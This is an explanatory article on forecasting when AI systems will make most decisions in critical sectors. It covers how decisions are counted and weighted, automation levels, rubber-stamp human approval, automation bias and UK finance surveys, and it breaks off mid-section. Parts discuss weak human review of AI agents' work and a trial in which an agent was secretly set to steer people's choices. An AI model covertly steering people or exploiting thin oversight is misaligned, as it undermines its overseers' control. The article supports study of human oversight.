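# Projecting when AI systems would hold most decision-making in critical sectors

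## What such a forecast claims and how it is put together

A forecast of AI decision-making gives a year by which artificial intelligence systems will make a stated share of decisions. The boldest forecasts give the year when AI will make more than half of the decisions in fields such as finance, health care, energy, defence and government. Any such date rests on a calculation, whether or not it is shown, in which the forecaster defines what counts as a decision, estimates how many AI makes now and projects how fast that number will grow.

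In June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps toward a goal rather than only answering as a chatbot does, would autonomously make "at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions" by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent senior leaders between February and April 2026. They expected 48% of "operational decisions where consistency and guardrails can be codified" to be "made by AI without human intervention" by 2030, up from 25% at the time of the survey.

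Gartner's claim covers working life in general and IBM's covers companies in 21 industries, so neither is about critical sectors as a whole. IBM's 48% is also a share only of decisions for which someone could write down the rules, so it is further from a majority of all decisions than it looks. If, for illustration, such decisions made up 40% of everything a company decides and AI made none of the rest, AI would make about 19% of the company's decisions.

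No statistical office appears to publish a series of the decision share, meaning the percentage of a defined set of decisions that AI systems make, against which to check these figures. British official surveys come fairly close, but they count businesses rather than decisions. According to the UK's Office for National Statistics, the proportion of businesses with 10 or more employees that use at least one AI technology rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* asked AI-using businesses whether they had "tools or systems that make decisions automatically without human involvement", and 5% said yes. A lender that automates every loan and a shop that automates one discount would each add one business to that 5%. The figure is also not directly comparable with the previous edition's results, because that edition put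 its questions on automated decisions to all businesses that handle digital data, whether or not they used AI.

In early 2025, a separate survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *AI Adoption Research*, asked businesses that use AI how much human oversight they apply to AI outputs or decisions. Only 2% reported no human input or checking, and 84% reported at least some. But the sample excluded public administration, defence, education and health, which are among the most important sectors for a forecast about critical decisions.

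### Critical sectors, and why anyone wants the date

A critical sector is one whose failure would endanger lives or the working of society. Governments keep lists. The American one, CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), has 16 entries:

- chemicals, critical manufacturing, and the defence industrial base
- energy, dams, nuclear reactors and materials, and water and wastewater
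- communications, information technology, and transportation
- financial services, commercial facilities, and food and agriculture
- health care and public health, emergency services, and government services and facilities

A sector counts as critical if the "incapacitation or destruction" of its assets, systems and networks would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

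The list is meant for protecting infrastructure, so it only roughly fits a forecast about decisions. It includes the companies that supply the armed forces but not the armed forces themselves, although military command is surely part of what people mean by AI decisions in defence. A forecaster who uses the list also has to explain how to combine the sectors. If every decision counts equally, card payments will far outweigh the operation of dams, and the "critical sector" total will mostly reflect payments.

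Planners are one audience for a majority date. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, lays out five futures so that departments can stress-test policies and prepare for contingencies. One of the uncertainties behind these futures is "how much autonomy will we grant it". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments fix observable triggers for rethinking their plans, such as the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. That threshold measures a share of research work rather than of decisions, but a majority share of decisions could serve as a trigger in the same way.

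Regulators have a more practical reason to want such a forecast. If they want people to keep the final word on some class of decisions, they can write that rule more easily before organisations have rebuilt their work around AI. To do that they need to see the change coming, and at present they mostly can't, even in the AI industry, which should find it easiest to measure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of the most advanced AI are passing their own research over to AI agents. These companies publish figures voluntarily and sporadically, and each uses its own metrics. The paper proposes a common reporting standard and argues that without one, policymakers can neither prepare for the risks nor act on proposals such as contingency plans and emergency orders.

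Another concern is the loss of human influence. The Government Office for Science lists AI systems operating outside human control and human dependence on AI among the possible sources of serious harm. Writers on AI risk use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of influence as institutions come to need people less. The date when AI makes most decisions is only a loose indicator of that loss. AI could make 90% of a hospital's decisions by scheduling its rooms and ordering its supplies, while doctors still made every life-or-death decision.

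### The working parts

Six choices go into the date: a definition, a baseline share, a growth curve, an assumption about acceleration, a ceiling and a threshold.

The definition determines which decisions are counted and what an AI system must do to count as having made one. An important distinction is whether the system has been delegated a decision, meaning given the authority to make it, or only asked for advice. Gartner (2025) predicted that AI agents would "augment or automate" half of all business decisions by 2027, eight days before it forecast that 15% would be made "autonomously" by 2028. The two forecasts can be consistent, because "augment" includes advice to a person who still decides and "autonomously" does not. Some measures combine advice and delegation in a single question. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a scoring scheme for companies, gives a middling score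 where AI recommends 10–30% of recurring decisions and a person approves them. The next score up is for companies that automate 30–55%, with people able to override. A company that moves up one step has changed both how much AI does and whether it recommends or decides, so a rising score can't be read as a rising share of decisions made by AI.

The baseline share is the decision share at the start of the projection. Gartner's starting point was 0% in 2024, while IBM's chief executives put theirs at 25% in 2026. The two figures describe different pools of decisions, and the second is an estimate by executives about their own companies, so the difference is unlikely to reflect real growth of 25 points in two years. Direct measurement is possible in narrow settings. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT and Gemini interactions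 from 6,304 users in the United States and India, and classified how much authority over financial decisions the users handed to the AI. Most wanted information or help forming a judgement, and they rarely delegated the execution of a financial decision. These results give a usable baseline for consumers who talk to chatbots about money, but not for decisions made inside a bank.

The growth curve is the formula that projects the share into future years. A straight line adds the same number of percentage points every year. An S-shaped curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer decisions remain for AI to take over. Both can pass through IBM's two figures, 25% in 2026 and 48% in 2030. They would then give similar dates for reaching 50%, which is close to the last figure, but different dates for reaching 80%. The choice of curve matters most when the threshold is far from the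 data, as it probably is for critical sectors.

Acceleration is a change in the speed of the rise. A forecaster who expects AI to improve faster and faster may let the curve steepen. Recent figures may encourage this choice. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its AI research work that its Claude models "lead" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. But these data cover only six months at one company, which used its own scale to measure technology it builds. A power grid or a benefits office could change at a very different speed.

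The ceiling is the level at which the share stops rising. Some decisions may stay with people however good the systems become, because of law, liability or preference. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the correct forecast is "never". But the ceiling can move. At some AI companies, AI agents now write most of the code while people still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues think these companies may soon begin to delegate those decisions too.

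The forecast predicts when the share of decisions made by AI systems will pass a threshold, usually 50% because "most" means more than half. Passing the threshold does not have to coincide with any particular event in a hospital or ministry.

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show how the parts fit together. The pool is all loan application decisions in one country, and a decision counts as AI-made if no person looks at it before it takes effect. The baseline share is 10% at the start of 2027, or one AI decision for every nine by people. The ratio of AI decisions to human ones doubles every two years, so AI's share follows an S-shaped curve. There is no acceleration, AI could in principle take over every decision, and the threshold is 50%.

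| Start of year | AI decisions for every 9 human ones | Decision share |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 10% |
| 2029 | 2 | 18% |
| 2031 | 4 | 31% |
| 2033 | 8 | 47% |
| 2035 | 16 | 64% |

The share reaches 50% when the ratio is nine to nine, so the ratio has to grow ninefold. That takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 doublings, or 6.3 years, so the crossing date (when the share first reaches the threshold) is spring 2033.

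Forecasters who agree on how good AI is at judging loans can still reach different crossing dates by changing a single assumption. If each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, the date moves up to autumn 2031. If the law instead reserves 40% of the decisions for people, the ceiling is 60%, and it makes sense to apply the doubling to the ratio of AI decisions to those still open to AI. That ratio starts at 10 to 50 and has to reach 50 to 10, a 25-fold rise, which takes 9.3 years and gives spring 2036. With a ceiling of 45%, the crossing never happens. If a stricter definition instead excludes every loan that a person could have reversed within a day, the baseline falls to 2% and the date is early 2038.

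### Three dates that people run together

People also misunderstand each other's forecasts because they are predicting the dates of different events. A system might judge loan applications as well as a good loan officer in one year (the capability date), start approving real loans at a few banks some years later (the deployment date), and approve most of a country's loans later still (the majority date).

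Sarma and colleagues draw a similar distinction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Their framework has three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products or workflows include the ability. *Societal transformation onset* is when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

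The majority date comes after deployment, but it is not the same as the date of the third stage, transformation. AI making 15% of lending or hiring decisions might be enough to change a labour market, and the transformation would then start long before AI held a majority. AI could also reach a majority first, if it took over most of a large pool of trivial decisions and little else changed.

The gap between the dates is disputed. When American manufacturing electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Sarma and colleagues cite that history but warn against relying on it, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and capable AI might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure seems to be weaker evidence here than it first appears, because it measures how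 fast people start to consult a tool, which is a much smaller step for an organisation than giving up the authority to decide.

Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap presumably reflects a belief that adoption is slow, but part is an effect of wording, because answers in such surveys shift a good deal when the question describes a similar outcome in different terms.

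Figures on how many organizations deploy AI are the easiest to mistake for figures showing that AI makes most decisions. Gartner (2026) predicts that at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. A government that automates a single type of permit would presumably qualify, so the prediction could come true even if AI made almost none of the decisions. In an earlier survey of 360 managers of business software, Gartner (2025) found that 75% were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some form of AI agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones.

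The date when AI reaches a given capability does not determine when it would hold most decision-making. Two Government Office for Science scenarios assume the same technical progress by 2030, with AI that matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In one, people remain "in the loop" for most tasks, and in the other, AI pushes them out. The office does not estimate how likely either scenario is.

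## What counts as a decision made by an AI system

Any estimate of the share of decisions made by AI systems depends on three choices: what counts as one decision, how much weight each decision gets (whether a card payment counts as much as a hospital closure, for example), and who counts as the decision-maker when a person and a machine both contributed. Changing any one of these can move the share past 50% even if what AI systems do stays the same.

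### The unit

Suppose a fund manager decides to buy €10 million of a company's shares, and an AI program splits the order into 2,000 trades, choosing the timing and size of each. If only the instruction to buy counts as a decision, a person made the only one. If each trade counts as well, AI made 2,000 of the 2,001 decisions, or 99.95%. A regulator worried about sudden market crashes has good reason to count trades, while a saver with a pension in the fund probably cares more about instructions.

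A loan is an easier unit, because each application gets one answer and the bank records it. But a credit committee sets the minimum score applicants need, and that one policy settles thousands of applications. If software applies the minimum, AI makes nearly all of the decisions when the unit is a loan and none when it is a policy.

Continuous control is even harder to divide into decisions. Software that checks the voltage on a power line every second makes 86,400 decisions a day if leaving the line alone counts as a decision, and perhaps a few dozen if only changes count. Organisations tend to automate small, repeated choices first, so counting decisions in smaller units usually gives AI a higher share and an earlier projected date for holding the majority. For critical sectors, a fairly good unit is an outcome that someone could contest, such as a refused loan, a hospital admission or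 a power cut to a district. This unit still misses policies, which people usually notice only through the individual cases those policies settle.

### The weight

The next illustration uses invented numbers for a sector that makes a million decisions a year.

| Kind of decision | Number | Value of each | Made by AI | Total value | Value decided by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 990,000 | €100 | 95% | €99 million | €94 million |
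| Middling | 9,900 | €50,000 | 20% | €495 million | €99 million |
| Major | 100 | €50 million | 0% | €5,000 million | €0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | | €5,594 million | €193 million |

AI makes 942,480 of the million decisions, or about 94%. It decides about 3.5% of the money.

This sector passed the 50% threshold long ago if decisions are counted by number. If they are weighted by value, AI could take over every routine and middling decision and still reach only 10.6%. It would also have to make 45 of the 100 major decisions to get past 50%. A forecast by value therefore depends mostly on whether boards and ministers will hand over their largest decisions, and progress in automating clerical work is little evidence that they will.

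Money is also an imperfect measure of what is at stake. If a 50-million-euro decision is a choice between two suppliers whose offers differ by one million, the decision is worth closer to one million. And some of the most serious decisions in critical sectors involve little money. If each of the 9,900 middling decisions put one life at risk and the others put none, AI's share weighted by lives would be 20%.

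Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose a formula that combines several of these considerations. It multiplies together the rate at which a system makes decisions, their average impact, the number of processes they reach, and the fraction that the system may put into effect without anyone substantively reversing them. Shu and Wei don't give a unit for impact, so the formula is more useful as a list of things to ask about than for calculating a share of decision-making.

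### Levels of automation

The rule for who decided has a longer history than the other two choices. In a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea robots, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The table below paraphrases a widely cited later version from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The percentages are invented, and the last column shows the AI share if a forecaster counts every decision at that level or higher as made by AI.

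| Level | What the computer does | Decisions at this level | AI share if the count starts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | 20% | – |
| 2 | Lists all the options | 5% | 80% |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | 10% | 75% |
| 4 | Recommends one | 13% | 65% |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if a person approves | 20% | 52% |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | 12% | 32% |
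| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | 10% | 20% |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | 6% | 10% |
| 9 | Acts, and itself selects which cases to report | 3% | 4% |
| 10 | Acts and takes no account of people | 1% | 1% |

A count that starts at level 4 includes advice, as Gartner's phrase "augment or automate" does. IBM's phrase "without human intervention" suggests starting at level 7, or arguably at level 6 when nobody uses the veto. Levels 5 and 6 are the hardest to classify, and they hold nearly a third of all decisions in this example. Whether AI already makes most of the decisions here depends entirely on how the forecaster classifies level 5.

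*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trade-off between two kinds of oversight that roughly match these levels. A person in the loop must approve each case, which gives the strongest control but is slow, and approval degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. A person over the loop watches and steps in only if something looks wrong, which allows the organisation to process far more cases, but harm to individuals is discovered late. An organisation under pressure to process more cases can therefore lose human control either by letting approval become rubber-stamping or by moving the person from in the loop to over it, and only the second would count as a change of level.

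Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. Hospital software might rank 500 scans by urgency with no human input and leave every diagnosis to a radiologist. A forecaster who counts only the selection of an action would record no AI decisions, even though the ranking affects how long each patient waits.

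*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) uses a different, three-way distinction for government. In government *through* algorithms, people keep the main authority and software carries out defined tasks, such as applying fixed tax rules to standardised returns. In government *by* algorithms, much of the decision-making shifts to the software, as when a predictive policing system allocates patrols, and people often only review its recommendations. Government *with* algorithms is a partnership, for example between city planners and software that models the effects of a policy.

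Their categories don't match the ten levels. Tax software that settles a return without anyone looking at it would be at level 7 or higher, but Engin and colleagues still count people as in charge, because the software only applies rules that people set. Patrol software whose plan an officer must approve would be at level 5, but it can belong in the *by* category. A forecaster using their categories would find less AI decision-making in tax offices and more in police departments than one using the levels.

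### Approval in name only

At level 5, the person approving may have studied the case for an hour or just clicked a button. The person has nominal control either way, but only studying the case gives much assurance of effective control, which is the power to change the outcome.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal company records and interviews with former employees, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") checked each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and the doctors signed off on denying the mismatches in batches. A former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

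Cigna told the reporters that their work was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) defended PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to physicians. According to Cigna, the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, runs only after the patient has received treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It also said that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims, that physicians can resubmit or appeal, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. The statement doesn't include how long those reviews take, so it neither confirms nor directly rebuts the 1.2-second figure.

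In Cigna's process, the share of decisions made by software depends on both the rule for who made a decision and the weight given to each decision. If a doctor's signature makes a denial a human decision, software made 94% of the decisions, by Cigna's own figure, and doctors made 6%. If a 1.2-second signature doesn't count, software made all of them, a difference of only six percentage points. But if the forecaster counts only denials, which are the decisions patients would contest, software's share is 0% under the first rule and 100% under the second.

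Cigna also says that PxDx is simple sorting technology, with no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. Matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but it may well not be AI. If only systems that learn from data count as AI, PxDx adds nothing to the share of decisions made by AI, and replacing its list with a trained model would raise that share even though people would make no fewer decisions. If all software counts, the share in insurance and payments was probably already high many years ago.

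The control that doctors lost may have passed to other people rather than to the machine. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, estimating that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added it. The people who wrote the list effectively controlled those denials, while the doctors who signed them had very little control. A forecaster who counts every unexamined case as a decision made by AI would miss this shift between groups of people.

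Appeals return some control to people, but only when someone files one. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, lost his first appeal and won only when an outside reviewer examined his records, seven months after the test.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed parts of a lawsuit over PxDx to proceed. At that stage a judge generally has to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true. On that basis, the court reasoned that the algorithm, not a doctor, denied the claims, and that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not oversee it. The court did not find that the allegations were true. It did weigh evidence on whether PxDx had processed three of the plaintiffs' claims, and concluded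 that it had not. Insurers have also disputed the role of algorithms in other lawsuits, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that plaintiffs can find it difficult to prove that role. Since it can be hard to establish what decided a single claim even in court, a survey of executives is unlikely to establish what makes the decisions across a whole sector.

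### How often people defer to a machine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) attributes this partly to a problem Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983, which is that automation leaves people to monitor the machine, the job they do worst.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured automation bias in two samples, one from the US Military Academy at West Point and one from the general public. Participants made an identification, then received a recommendation from an AI system and could change their answer. The experimenters recorded automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong recommendation. The rate was 9.0% in one sample (143 instances) and 3.9% in the other (20 instances).

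Both rates may be lower than in real approval work. The participants had already committed to an answer, and *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduces overreliance. A reviewer who sees the recommendation first doesn't have this protection. The experiment also left out errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

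Effort also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. At Cigna, agreeing with the software took a click, while disagreeing would presumably have meant opening the patient's file.

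The evidence for automation bias is mixed, however. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Among studies in which experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs, three found much weaker evidence and four found none. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

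Radiologists and loan officers may therefore defer less than the laboratory results imply, provided their employers reward careful review. Cigna's medical directors were experts doing their own jobs, but they received monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. Deference can also fade with experience. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned toward their earlier practice. A baseline share measured soon after deployment could therefore be too high.

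### Execution, review and decision-making at AI companies

The report on AI companies by Pistillo and colleagues (Apollo Research, November 2026) makes the rule for who decided more precise by splitting delegation into execution, review and decision-making. Execution is doing the work, such as writing research code. Review is checking that work and monitoring the agents that do it. Decision-making covers direction-setting and authorisation. Direction-setting is choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation is making go/no-go decisions with severe or hard-to-reverse effects, such as whether to approve a large training run or deploy a model.

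AI's share of decisions in the same industry differs greatly across the three parts. In execution, Anthropic estimates that AI does at least large chunks of the task in over 90% of its AI research and development work. In review, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review less than 0.01% of all agent activity. But people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. A forecaster could defensibly put the AI share at these companies above 90%, above 99.99% or near zero, depending on which part they measure.

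The report switches between these meanings. Its summary cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of research work, and takes it to mean that the company is increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. But Section 1.2.3 calls decision-making the least advanced of the three parts and says that people still set the higher-level directions.

The definition behind the figure favours section 1.2.3. AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. This is close to level 5 on the ten-level scale. Under this definition, AI makes many small choices within a task but doesn't necessarily decide whether a model is safe to release. *rTaste* (2026), a study of the research judgement of AI agents, cites a risk assessment that also supports this section. The assessment,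 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

The summary's reading could still be closer to the truth if the human approvals are nominal. Pistillo and colleagues draw on a 1997 economics paper by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). Those with the formal right tend to approve whatever the people preparing the options propose. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a recent trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They don't say how often people would have chosen that option with a neutral agent, so the 86% doesn't measure the agent's influence.

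A more direct test, proposed by Pistillo and colleagues, is to give human approvers deliberately flawed proposals and record how many they override. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the test's organisers already know. There appears to be no published test of this kind for people who review AI agents' work. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more alert than usual, so the results would probably overstate how many errors they normally catch.

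Such a test would let a forecaster split level 5, where a person approves the AI's recommendation, between people and AI instead of assigning it all to one or the other. In the invented table of levels, AI acts without approval in 32% of decisions, and level 5 accounts for another 20%. AI's effective share of decisions is then roughly 32% plus the 20% multiplied by the fraction of planted errors that approvers miss. If they miss half, the share is 42%. They would have to miss 90% for it to reach 50%. This calculation assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, which the test's designers would need to check.

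### Combining the sectors

Even if we know the share of decisions that AI systems make in each sector, "most decision-making in critical sectors" could mean that the average share is above 50%, that more than half of the sectors are above 50%, or that every sector is. The shares in this illustration are invented.

| Sector | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
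| Energy | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Transport | 40% | 60% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| Health | 30% | 45% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Government | 20% | 30% | 45% | 70% | 85% |
| Defence | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Average of the six | 41% | 53% | 64% | 78% | 87% |
| Sectors above 50% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The average across sectors is above 50% by 2035, when only half of the sectors are. Most sectors are above 50% by 2040, and all of them are by 2060. Pooling the decisions from all sectors gives an even earlier date. If finance accounts for 95 of every 100 decisions and each other sector accounts for one, the pooled share is 87% in 2030.

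The date by which AI systems would hold most decision-making in every sector depends only on the slowest sector, which in this example is defence, so more data on banks would not improve the forecast. The simple average lets a high share in one sector offset a low share in another, which seems wrong if the concern is whether people still run the armed forces.

A geometric mean reduces that problem. It multiplies the six shares and takes the sixth root, so a very low share pulls the result down sharply. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* combines its measures of an industry's susceptibility to AI in this way so that a strength in one can't fully offset a weakness in another. For 2035, the geometric mean is 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 53%. The crossing date under the geometric mean is therefore between 2035 and 2040. If humans made every decision in defence, the geometric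 mean would stay at zero whatever the other five shares were.

The same facts could also give different dates depending on how sectors are divided. CISA lists 16 sectors, so a majority is nine, but a government that put dams and nuclear reactors under energy would count one sector where CISA counts three.

An average can also hide places where AI already runs everything. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people at AI companies may stay involved in most research on average while AI leads every task in one line of research. They want companies to report each type of task separately and flag any line of research in which AI leads all the work. Health ministries could do the same for hospitals, since AI's share of decisions might be 30% nationally while a few hospitals let AI handle admission, treatment and discharge with no effective human control.

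## How large the AI share is now, sector by sector

Finance probably has better data than any other critical sector on how much authority AI systems hold. But its main surveys count firms or pieces of software rather than decisions, so estimating AI's share of decisions from them takes some guesswork.

### British banks and insurers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of British financial firms, have surveyed firms about AI four times. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives the results of the third survey, whose 118 respondents included 50 UK banks, 19 insurance firms and 18 international banks. Respondents described their AI "use cases", which are roughly separate applications, such as a fraud detector or a customer chatbot. They reported that 55% of these involved some automated decision-making and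 2% involved fully autonomous decision-making.

The figures between those two are harder to interpret. The report describes 24% "of those" use cases as semi-autonomous, meaning they make a range of decisions themselves but have human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones. Read literally, that is 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all use cases, but the 24% may also be a share of all use cases. A chart caption describes the figures as percentages of firms, but they are probably percentages of use cases, because the main text and the summary both refer to use cases.

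The share of use cases that are autonomous can differ greatly from the share of decisions AI makes. In an invented example, a bank has 50 AI use cases. One blocks or allows 10 million card payments a year without human review, and each of the other 49 helps staff make 10,000 decisions. Only 2% of the use cases are fully autonomous, but AI makes about 95% of the decisions. The survey also leaves out decisions for which firms use no AI. If the bank's staff make another 20 million such decisions, AI's share falls to about 33%.

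The survey reports materiality and autonomy separately, so it doesn't show whether the autonomous 2% includes anything important. Firms rated 62% of their use cases as low in materiality and 16% as high, based on factors such as the money involved, the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. The survey also defines AI broadly. The most common type of model, at 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting, an established statistical technique that combines many small decision trees and has little in common with a chatbot.

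The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which had detailed questions about AI agents. Firms could report more than one kind of agent:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
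|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Both surveys produced a figure of 2%, but the 2024 figure is a share of use cases and the 2026 figure is a share of firms (about two of 105), so they don't show whether the AI share changed in those two years. The newer question may also miss older automated systems, because a bank might not call a model that blocks suspicious payments an agent.

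Counting firms also gives a small broker the same weight as a large bank. Law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the high-materiality ones. The 2% figure would understate how far autonomy has spread if the two firms with broadly autonomous agents were among those ten, and could easily overstate it if they were small start-ups.

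The survey is more informative about which decisions firms are keeping from agents. No more than 9% of respondents used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within the next year. For automated customer communications, 16% used agents at the time of the survey, and 34% either used them or planned to within the next year. Firms seem to be letting agents talk to customers well before letting them decide customers' cases.

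All of these answers depend on firms knowing what their software does. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, only 24% of respondents said they understood the third-party systems they use in depth, and outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms consider most important. A bank could well underreport the autonomy of a product it bought. The results also describe the participating firms rather than the whole sector, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, so even the rise in the share of firms using AI, from 75% to 86%, should be read with caution.

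### Using AI and handing over decisions

Another survey, published in June 2026 by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance and cited by CIO Dive, found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. These figures imply that about 58% of all the firms have agents with some autonomy, compared with 2% in the British survey.

The two surveys covered different firms, but most of the gap probably comes from different meanings of "autonomy". An agent that files documents according to fixed rules has some autonomy in the ordinary sense, and 46% of the British firms had agents that act within predefined rules. Counting those agents as autonomous narrows the gap from 56 points to 12. A forecaster who uses the 58% as a baseline for decisions made without human involvement is in effect assuming that AI systems already hold most decision-making.

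Figures for AI use are higher still. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of surveyed financial firms were adopting AI at some level, and that 40% had reached what it classes as an advanced stage. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) reports that JPMorganChase's internal AI system gained 200,000 users within eight months of release, and that Bank of America says more than 90% of its employees use its internal assistant.

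Every employee at a bank could use an AI assistant to find documents and draft emails while people still decided every loan, so high adoption doesn't mean that AI is making decisions. Sisodia compares the adoption figures with the 2% of use cases that were fully autonomous in 2024, and infers that financial institutions are automating parts of their work faster than they are delegating final responsibility. This is plausible, and the reluctance over trades and payments in the 2026 survey supports it. The 2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single use case can cover most of a bank's decisions.

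In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) make the same distinction for the economy as a whole, noting that a firm may use AI tools without delegating any economically meaningful authority to them. They wanted comparable data across firms or sectors on the tasks delegated to AI and how often people override it, but write that such data "are not yet available globally". General adoption series, such as the US Census Bureau's on businesses' use of AI, don't fill this gap.

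AI developers also have data on the traffic to their own models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025) describes Anthropic's analysis of how businesses use its Claude models through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the models directly. In September 2025, 77% of this use followed automation patterns, often including "full task delegation", rather than collaboration with a person.

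The 77% figure is a poor baseline for AI's share of decisions in any sector. Businesses often use an API because they want software to run without someone typing, so this traffic is likely to be more automated than the rest of their AI use. The denominator also leaves out all the work they do without Claude. And a fully delegated task, such as translating a contract or extracting figures from invoices, may not include a decision that anyone would want to contest.

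### Algorithmic trading

Traders handed some stock market decisions to software long before AI agents existed. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines features of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity, with limited or no human intervention. This definition is close to the one used for delegation to AI, except that the algorithm doesn't have to learn from data.

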